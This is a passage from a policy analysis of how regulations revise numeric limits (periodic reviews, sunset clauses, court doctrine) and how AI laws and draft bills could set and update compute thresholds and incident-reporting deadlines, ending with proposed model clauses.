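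The researchers collected 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, by searching an earlier survey of agencies and asking lawyers and officials for examples. They excluded more than half, either because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried the initiative out or because it changed only minor matters such as paperwork. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes either changed rules without gathering new evidence or gathered evidence without changing rules. For instance, the highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

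Five programmes were left, covering air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The share among ordinary rules is probably lower than five in 32, because the search started from initiatives that already had a reputation for revising rules, though it was informal and may have missed some.

The air pollution programme is the most developed of the five. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the science and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after somebody sued. Even so, the reviews tightened some limits and relaxed others.

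They also replaced a poor proxy. EPA at first measured all airborne particles. As studies linked the harm to small ones, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues credit this partly to the connection between the rules and the growing body of research. Congress also set aside extra money for particle research for the coming reviews, and funders would have little reason to pay for such research if the number were never going to be reopened.

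In aviation, reviews follow accidents instead of a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each civil air accident and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Across all forms of transport, the authorities have adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule.

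Later work on reviews is not much more encouraging. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University reported in *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) that they had found at least 40 US statutes requiring periodic reviews. About half set an interval, such as every five years, and the rest use words like "periodically". Agencies carry out these reviews inconsistently, though officials told Bennear and Wiener that a clear interval in a statute helps. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (2021), they attribute part of the slow progress to a mismatch between the goals of reviews and the institutions that run them.

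British departments must review most significant regulations within five years. Fewer than 40% of regulations get their review on time, according to *Defra improves performance on post implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's regulatory work. Pressure from the committee helped cut the backlog from over 80 reviews in April 2025 to 47 that December, but the backlog was still 47 the following May, according to the committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). Some departments had cleared old reviews while new ones became overdue.

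The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, points out that departments face no consequence for skipping a review and may prefer not to expose their own mistakes. It reports that Australia completes nearly all its reviews on time because the government names late departments. Australia's record doesn't show whether the reviews correct bad numbers, since a review can finish on time and still leave a bad number in place.

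Bennear and Wiener also noticed that statutes rarely explain why they chose a particular interval. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that each review costs c, and that an ageing number does k more harm per year with every year since its last revision. Reviewing every T years then costs, on average, c/T + kT/2 a year. This is lowest when:

T = √(2c/k)

If a review costs $2 million and the annual harm grows by $1 million each year, the best interval between reviews is two years. If technology starts changing four times as fast, so that k is $4 million, the best interval falls to one year. Bennear and Wiener suggest that reviews should become more frequent in proportion to the rate of change. In this model, the best frequency rises only with the square root of that rate, because extra reviews cost money. The model assumes that each review corrects the number, but the British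 and American records give little support for that assumption.

### Sunset clauses and the information-sharing law

Unlike a review, a sunset clause penalizes inaction, because the rule expires if nobody acts. The US health department adopted a similar policy, but it never took effect. Many of the department's regulations would have expired after ten years unless officials had assessed them, including by checking whether technology had changed, according to Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules*.

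Sunset clauses do remove laws. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired, contrary to the usual assumption that legislators always renew them. But his findings cast doubt on the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the 50 US states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation, though reducing regulation is different from keeping it up to date.

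Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research as mixed and notes that several states repealed or softened their sunset laws. The most favorable evidence comes from the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, which presents a study by one of its own staff. The study associates sunset laws for agencies with a 27 to 60% rise in economic output per person, an effect far too large to attribute to a review procedure. It also concludes, more believably, that the threat of expiry must be real and the legislature must be able to do the reviews.

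Legislators can fail to renew a law on time even when they support it, as happened with the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits, including under competition law, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions attached to government funding bills. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the act has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years.

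Both parties support a long renewal, the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one, and a House committee approved a bill unanimously. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, has blocked it. The expiry date gives him leverage to seek an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with sharing technical data about attacks.

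The September 2026 extension of the cybersecurity information-sharing law moved its expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, three dozen business groups asked for another ten years, citing the threat from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). On 8 December, three days before the law was due to expire, the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027, with another short extension of the law. A longer renewal may become easier in the new year, when Democrats take over the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

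The damage so far seems modest. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in how companies share information, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. He wants the law to cover new kinds of information, such as signs that someone is copying an AI model by distillation. The expiry date was supposed to prompt this sort of update, but Congress has spent more than a year extending the 2015 text a few months at a time.

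Expiry doesn't always take effect on the date in the statute, either. The authority for a major US electronic surveillance programme expired earlier in 2026, but Matishak reports that the programme can run until March 2027, when its last annual court certification expires.

### Legal limits on fast change

To change a number, most US agencies must publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones in the final rule, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act also lets anyone affected ask an agency to change an existing rule, and the agency must explain a refusal. It exempts internal agency management and military or foreign affairs. These exemptions help to explain the table, since CISA's directives bind only federal agencies and BIS can put an export rule into force before taking comments. OSHA has to persuade the public, and then often a court, before a rule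 changes.

Courts also defer less to agencies than they used to. Until 2024, under the Chevron doctrine, they generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in Loper Bright on 28 June 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

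The Center for Progressive Reform's *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* examined 91 rulings from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 57% of them, compared with more than 70% under the old doctrine. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court decided that Congress had given them discretion, but only four of the 19 in which it found the text unambiguous. The center campaigns for stronger regulation. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an opposing group, accepts the lower win rate and considers it the ruling's intended effect.

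These figures probably exaggerate how much careful drafting can achieve, since a judge who agrees with an agency may be more willing to find that Congress gave it discretion. Still, a legislature that wants a number to change should say in the statute who may change it and on what grounds. An agency that tries to depart from a number fixed in the text will usually lose in court. Loper Bright concerns only what a statute means. OSHA lost its 428 limits in 1992 mainly because its evidence was thin, a problem it would face today under any doctrine.

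EU law sets a different limit. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission may supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. In a 2012 case on sea border surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice held that essential elements are those that require political choices. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the compute threshold, so a modest change looks legally safe. If the Commission raised it so far that almost no model qualified, a challenger could argue that it had made a political choice that belonged to Parliament and the Council.

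Tying a number to a private standard doesn't update it automatically in US federal regulations. An agency that writes such a standard into its regulations adopts one dated edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency adopts those too. This stops a private body from changing the law by itself. For this sort of reason, OSHA was still enforcing a 1968 list while ACGIH revised its own every year. The Supreme Court set a firmer limit on private lawmaking in 1936, when it struck down a statute that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest.

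Copyright is the other difficulty, because standards bodies fund their work partly by selling copies, so people may have to buy the rules they must obey. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed the non-profit Public.Resource.Org to post standards that had become law. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the same group in a dispute over toy safety standards, finding an overriding public interest in access. Free access makes the rules fairer, but it may leave standards bodies with less money for the frequent revisions that made their work attractive to lawmakers.

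### The case for slowness

A new number does no good until people can comply with it. If a factory needs 18 months to install ventilation and the limit changes every 12, each limit will be replaced before the factory can finish the work to meet it. Organisations that must automate their certificates by 2029 can at least plan for a 47-day limit, because nobody expects it to change before then.

McCray and colleagues suggest similar reasons why agencies leave old rules unchanged. It may be unfair to make somebody comply with a rule that may soon be softened, and frequent changes can look weak or unprincipled. Some officials also told them that their agencies lacked the resources to re-examine old rules while writing new ones. The researchers speculate that many companies would rather have a badly designed rule than a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear losing to richer opponents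 each time a rule is reopened. If so, both sides may prefer to keep a number even when they dislike it.

A number that is easy to tighten is also easy to loosen, which is the more serious worry. The executive branch wrote the chip limits quickly and relaxed its licensing policy just as quickly in January 2026. President Trump revoked the federal compute threshold on his own authority, while California's copy survived because the state legislature had passed it.

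Agencies may be steadier than this suggests. Vanderbilt's Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack looked at regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld under Chevron between 2004 and 2024. Agencies rarely reversed their reading of the law afterwards, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. But all of those regulations had gone through notice and comment, and that slow procedure may have kept them stable. The study doesn't cover directives, executive orders or licensing policies, which an administration can change in a day.

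Legislators can delay changes to a number in the direction they fear without delaying changes in the other. In 1997, Congress required a 180-day wait before the threshold for computer exports could be loosened. This guarded against hasty decisions but also kept Apple's desktop under the notification rule for a few months.

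## How AI rules could set and revise their numbers

The AI laws passed so far state their compute thresholds as fixed numbers of operations. Critics have proposed replacing these with thresholds that follow the largest model yet trained, or that depend on a developer's revenue or spending, or on how well a model does in tests. Legislators could also keep a fixed number but make it expire, or let an agency change it within limits.

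### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

Kumar and Manning, who forecast how many models would pass the fixed thresholds, also considered a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect 14 to 16 new models a year to qualify from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. Unlike the count for a fixed threshold, this number shows no clear upward trend.

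The count stays stable because the large training runs share a limited supply of chips. In 2023, training all the models within a factor of ten of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. Gemini itself took 5 × 10^25 of that, which left 7.2 × 10^25 for the others. Each of them needed at least 5 × 10^24 to be within a factor of ten, so there could be at most 14 others. If every run grows fivefold, the compute left for the others and the minimum for each both grow fivefold, so the maximum is still 14.

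Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the threshold would have been 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Gemini would have raised it to 5.0 × 10^24 in December 2023, Grok-3 to 4.6 × 10^25 in February 2025, and Grok 4 to about 5 × 10^25 in July 2025.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Enters | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | March 2023 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | December 2023 | About July 2025 |
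| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | July 2024 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Never | Not applicable |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | February 2025 | When a run exceeds 4.6 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | July 2025 | When a run exceeds 5 × 10^27 |

The rule would have stopped covering Llama after seven months, although Meta had not changed the model. Gemini is almost exactly at the threshold that Grok 4 set, so a small error in the estimate for either model could change whether the rule still covers Gemini. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the rule covers a record-setting model for about 17 months and a model half that size for a year.

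A developer can't be sure in advance whether the rule will cover its model. Suppose a company began training a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2024, four times the threshold at that time. It hired testers and wrote a safety plan, but by the model's release in March, Grok-3 had raised the threshold and the rule no longer applied. It is rarer for a model that seemed exempt to turn out to be covered, because the record never falls, though estimates of it can. If Grok-3 took half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the threshold in February 2025 was 2.3 × 10^25, and the rule still covered Llama until Grok 4 came out in July.

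The uncertainty is worse today because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest training run. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the threshold, but if the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, anyone, including competitors, could multiply it by ten to find the size of that run.

The more basic objection is that a relative threshold stops covering a model when somebody else trains a bigger one, even though the first model is no safer. One huge, wasteful training run could exempt almost the whole industry. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator that wants to focus limited staff time on the newest models, but it can't keep dangerous capabilities under control.

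A rule could also define the frontier by rank. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it was released. This approach needs data only on the biggest models, whereas a percentile definition changes with the number of small models in the database. But developers would get even less warning, since a rival's release could push a model into eleventh place overnight.

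### Thresholds on revenue and spending

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models. Thresholds written before reasoning models existed would have missed them, and a model that keeps learning after release may never have a final version to measure.

Money tests also protect small companies. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection has merit because falling computing costs bring any fixed compute threshold within reach of smaller companies.

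A threshold on training cost adjusts for falling compute prices, because the amount of compute a developer can use before reaching it rises each year. But better algorithms will also get more capability out of each operation, so a developer could build a much more capable model before the rule applied.

Revenue tests can miss well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an early draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, covered only developers with at least $50 million in annual revenue and kept the heavier duties for those with at least $500 million. A laboratory with no revenue could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under that draft.

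*Congress moves at tech pace* says a later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, fixes this. Its lowest tier has no revenue test, and the duties to publish information and report incidents start on the day a developer passes the compute threshold. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer is in the higher "large" tier if it has revenue above $50 million and also spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For the "very large" tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

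### Capability tests and combined thresholds

A test of what a model can do comes closest to measuring the danger that lawmakers care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds based on risk evaluations promising. It also explains that they are hard to use, because a developer learns the result only after training, too late for a rule about protecting the model during training, and because experts do not yet agree on which evaluations to trust.

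They recommend asking when a metric becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The table applies these questions to the main candidates.

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through cloud companies' records | Weak guide to risk |
| Compute relative to the largest run | Only if it knows its rivals' figures | Only with confidential reports | Exempts models that are no safer than before |
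| Revenue or AI spending | During or after the financial year | Yes, through audited accounts | Misses cheap but capable models |
| Test results | After training | Yes, with access to the model | Disagreement about the tests |
| Number of users | After release | Poorly for models anyone can download | Harm may come first |

Outside checks matter because a company that alone decides whether a rule applies to it may exempt itself. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI policy as a warning of this.

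They conclude that no single measure is enough and that compute should serve at most as a first filter. Legislators should choose measures that match the rule's purpose and make it possible to replace both the measure and the number. The commenters on their draft, who sent more than 60 submissions, agreed that thresholds must change over time but disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having.

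*From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a two-step approach in which compute determines who must assess a model's risks, and the results determine any further duties. The EU's code of practice applies a similar idea to timing. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), developers must re-evaluate a model when its training compute, the compute it uses in operation, or its access to tools changes enough, rather than on a fixed date.

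If a rule combines several tests and applies only when every test is met, a company can avoid it by staying below one of the limits. The 2022 chip controls covered only chips that reached two limits, so Nvidia avoided them by slowing its chips' connections while keeping their processing speed. California's heaviest duties likewise apply only to companies that reach both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. A rule that applies when a model meets any one test is harder to avoid but covers more harmless models, so it works best for duties that take little effort, such as notifying the regulator.

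### Expiry dates and limited powers

The draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An expiry date on a threshold would force legislators to review it after a similar period, in which the largest training runs could grow 125-fold. But the US information-sharing law has lapsed several times despite support from both parties, and a lapsed threshold would leave no model covered. Legislators could reduce that danger by writing a default into the law, such as tripling the threshold each year unless the regulator decided otherwise. Companies would know the default in advance, though it might be wrong.

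Giving an agency the power to revise the number is politically harder. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns and asked for annual advice instead, according to the California Assembly analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Limits in the law would address the fear that an agency might extend its own reach, but they would not make an unwilling agency act. The European Commission, for example, has not used its power to revise its compute threshold.

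### Numbers in proposed treaties

Some campaigners and researchers want an international agreement to stop the most dangerous training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures common in regulatory proposals: 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a group of connected chips. At full speed, a group at the chip limit would reach the training limit in about 28 hours, and a group a tenth as large would reach it in less than 12 days. To enforce the training limit, inspectors would therefore also have to watch groups much smaller than the chip limit.

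Barnett argues that a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold, guided by a broad set of capability tests. If passing the tests used to take 10^25 FLOP and a new model passes with 2 × 10^24, the panel could lower the threshold to 2 × 10^24, or to 10^24 for a twofold safety margin.

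Each cut to the threshold makes cheating easier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how eight proposals would enforce such an agreement. If the threshold fell, inspectors could still monitor the chips they knew about, but they would struggle to find hidden ones. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips could break the treaty in the same time, in a building that satellites might miss.

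Governments would also have to accept the panel's decisions. When the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement revised their export list in 2002, the United States took a year to apply the new computer limit, even though the change loosened the rules.

### Bills in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress has not. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

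*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals from early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's numbers could stay in force alongside the federal ones.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, may grow. For example, if a company's largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and it agreed to at most triple its training compute each year, the next year's limit would be 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Such a limit changes with the technology, but it gives companies a reason to make their starting point as high as possible.

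Companies would have time to prepare, because most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The largest training runs could grow 11-fold in that time, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

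Anthropic's draft AI safety bill relies on fixed numbers. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The 72-hour period starts too late, because an evaluator who finds an imminent danger in the first week could wait until the whole assessment is finished to report it.

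### The case for fixed numbers and the case for none

With a fixed threshold, every company can tell whether the law applies, and an official can't quietly relax it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's clear scope but warns that the threshold will become outdated. It says algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take an eighth as much in four years.

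How much an outdated threshold matters depends on what it triggers. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. If a threshold only makes a few companies publish reports, an outdated number leads to some unnecessary paperwork or some missed evidence. An outdated number could be disastrous if the threshold decides who must secure a dangerous model.

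Others would rely on a general duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting one in September, along with a power to block unsafe models. Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards partly supports this approach. Numeric thresholds are worthwhile when many people face similar situations, but only a few companies build frontier models, and the models differ. A duty of care also covers dangers that nobody thought to measure.

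But courts usually apply a general duty after somebody has suffered harm, and they would have few earlier cases to guide them. Such a duty is weakest for reporting. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it, and could have argued that this was reasonable, which would have been harder under a 24-hour deadline.

### A model clause for incident deadlines

A law can combine a general duty with numbers that a regulator may adjust. An incident clause could read:

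- *Purpose:* This clause exists so that people can act before harm from an AI incident spreads.
- *Number:* A developer must report an incident without undue delay to the regulator and to any organisation it affected. It has at most 24 hours if a model entered a system without permission or somebody is in danger, and 15 days otherwise.
- *Clock start:* Time runs from when the developer has information that would make a reasonable person suspect an incident. The developer must check the logs of every run with internet access within 14 days. If it fails to check, time runs from the fourteenth day.
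- *Review:* The regulator reviews the numbers every year. It also does so within 60 days if, over any six months, a quarter of incidents spread before the report arrived or a quarter of reports contained serious errors.
- *Decision:* The regulator decides after an outside panel publishes its advice, and gives reasons even if it changes nothing.
- *Limits:* The regulator may set the 24 hours anywhere from 6 to 72 hours, the 15 days from 5 to 30 days and the 14 days from 3 to 30 days.
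- *Notice:* Changes take effect after 30 days.

The purpose comes first because the GDPR contains no explanation of its 72-hour deadline, which makes it hard to say whether 96 hours would be worse. The clock starts with a reasonable suspicion because companies can postpone a formal "determination", as they can under the SEC's rule. The duty to check logs keeps companies from benefiting by not looking for problems.

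The review looks for deadlines that are too long or too short, since rushed reports contain mistakes. A separate panel gives advice because all five successful programmes that McCray and colleagues found kept the assessment of evidence separate from the decision. Thirty days is enough notice because companies only have to change a procedure, not install equipment.

### A model clause for compute thresholds

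- *Purpose:* This threshold identifies models that the regulator should examine, before their training starts. Passing it does not mean that a model is dangerous.
- *Number:* The threshold is 10^26 FLOP.
- *Measurement:* The developer counts all training operations, including reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data. It files an estimate before it starts, and the threshold on that day applies to the model permanently.
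- *Exceptions:* The regulator may add a model below the threshold if it matches covered models in published tests, and may exempt an ordinary model above it.
- *Review:* The regulator reviews the threshold every year. It also does so within 90 days if more than 30 new models pass the threshold in a year, or if five models below it match covered ones. If both happen, it must advise the legislature on whether to replace the measure.
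- *Decision:* The regulator decides in the same way as for incident deadlines.
- *Limits:* The regulator may raise or lower the threshold by at most a factor of five a year, and must keep it between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP.
- *Notice:* An increase takes effect after 60 days and a cut after six months.

The number matches the laws in California and New York. It also lies between a tenth of Grok 4's compute and a tenth of the compute that the trend suggests for today's largest run. The regulator can still aim for a tenth of the largest run's compute at each review, but a company will know which number applies when it starts training.

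With 30 new models a year, an office the size of the EU's, which has 36 evaluators, would have about one evaluator per model. If many models pass the threshold while capable ones stay below it, no single number will fix both problems. US officials had a similar problem with MTOPS and took more than five years to replace the measure. That delay is why the clause requires advice as soon as signs of these problems appear.

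A fivefold limit on changes lets the threshold keep pace with the largest training runs and prevents a new administration from abolishing it in a day, as President Trump did with the federal one. If the regulator raised the threshold fivefold every year, it would reach 10^28 in just under three years, and the regulator would then have to go back to the legislature. Unlike a sunset clause, this would keep the last number in force while legislators debated.

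When a threshold is lowered, newly covered companies need time to prepare, but companies exempted by an increase need none. A long wait before an increase would repeat the mistake of the 180-day rule that caught Apple's desktop. The largest training runs grow by about 30% in 60 days and by a factor of about 2.2 in six months.
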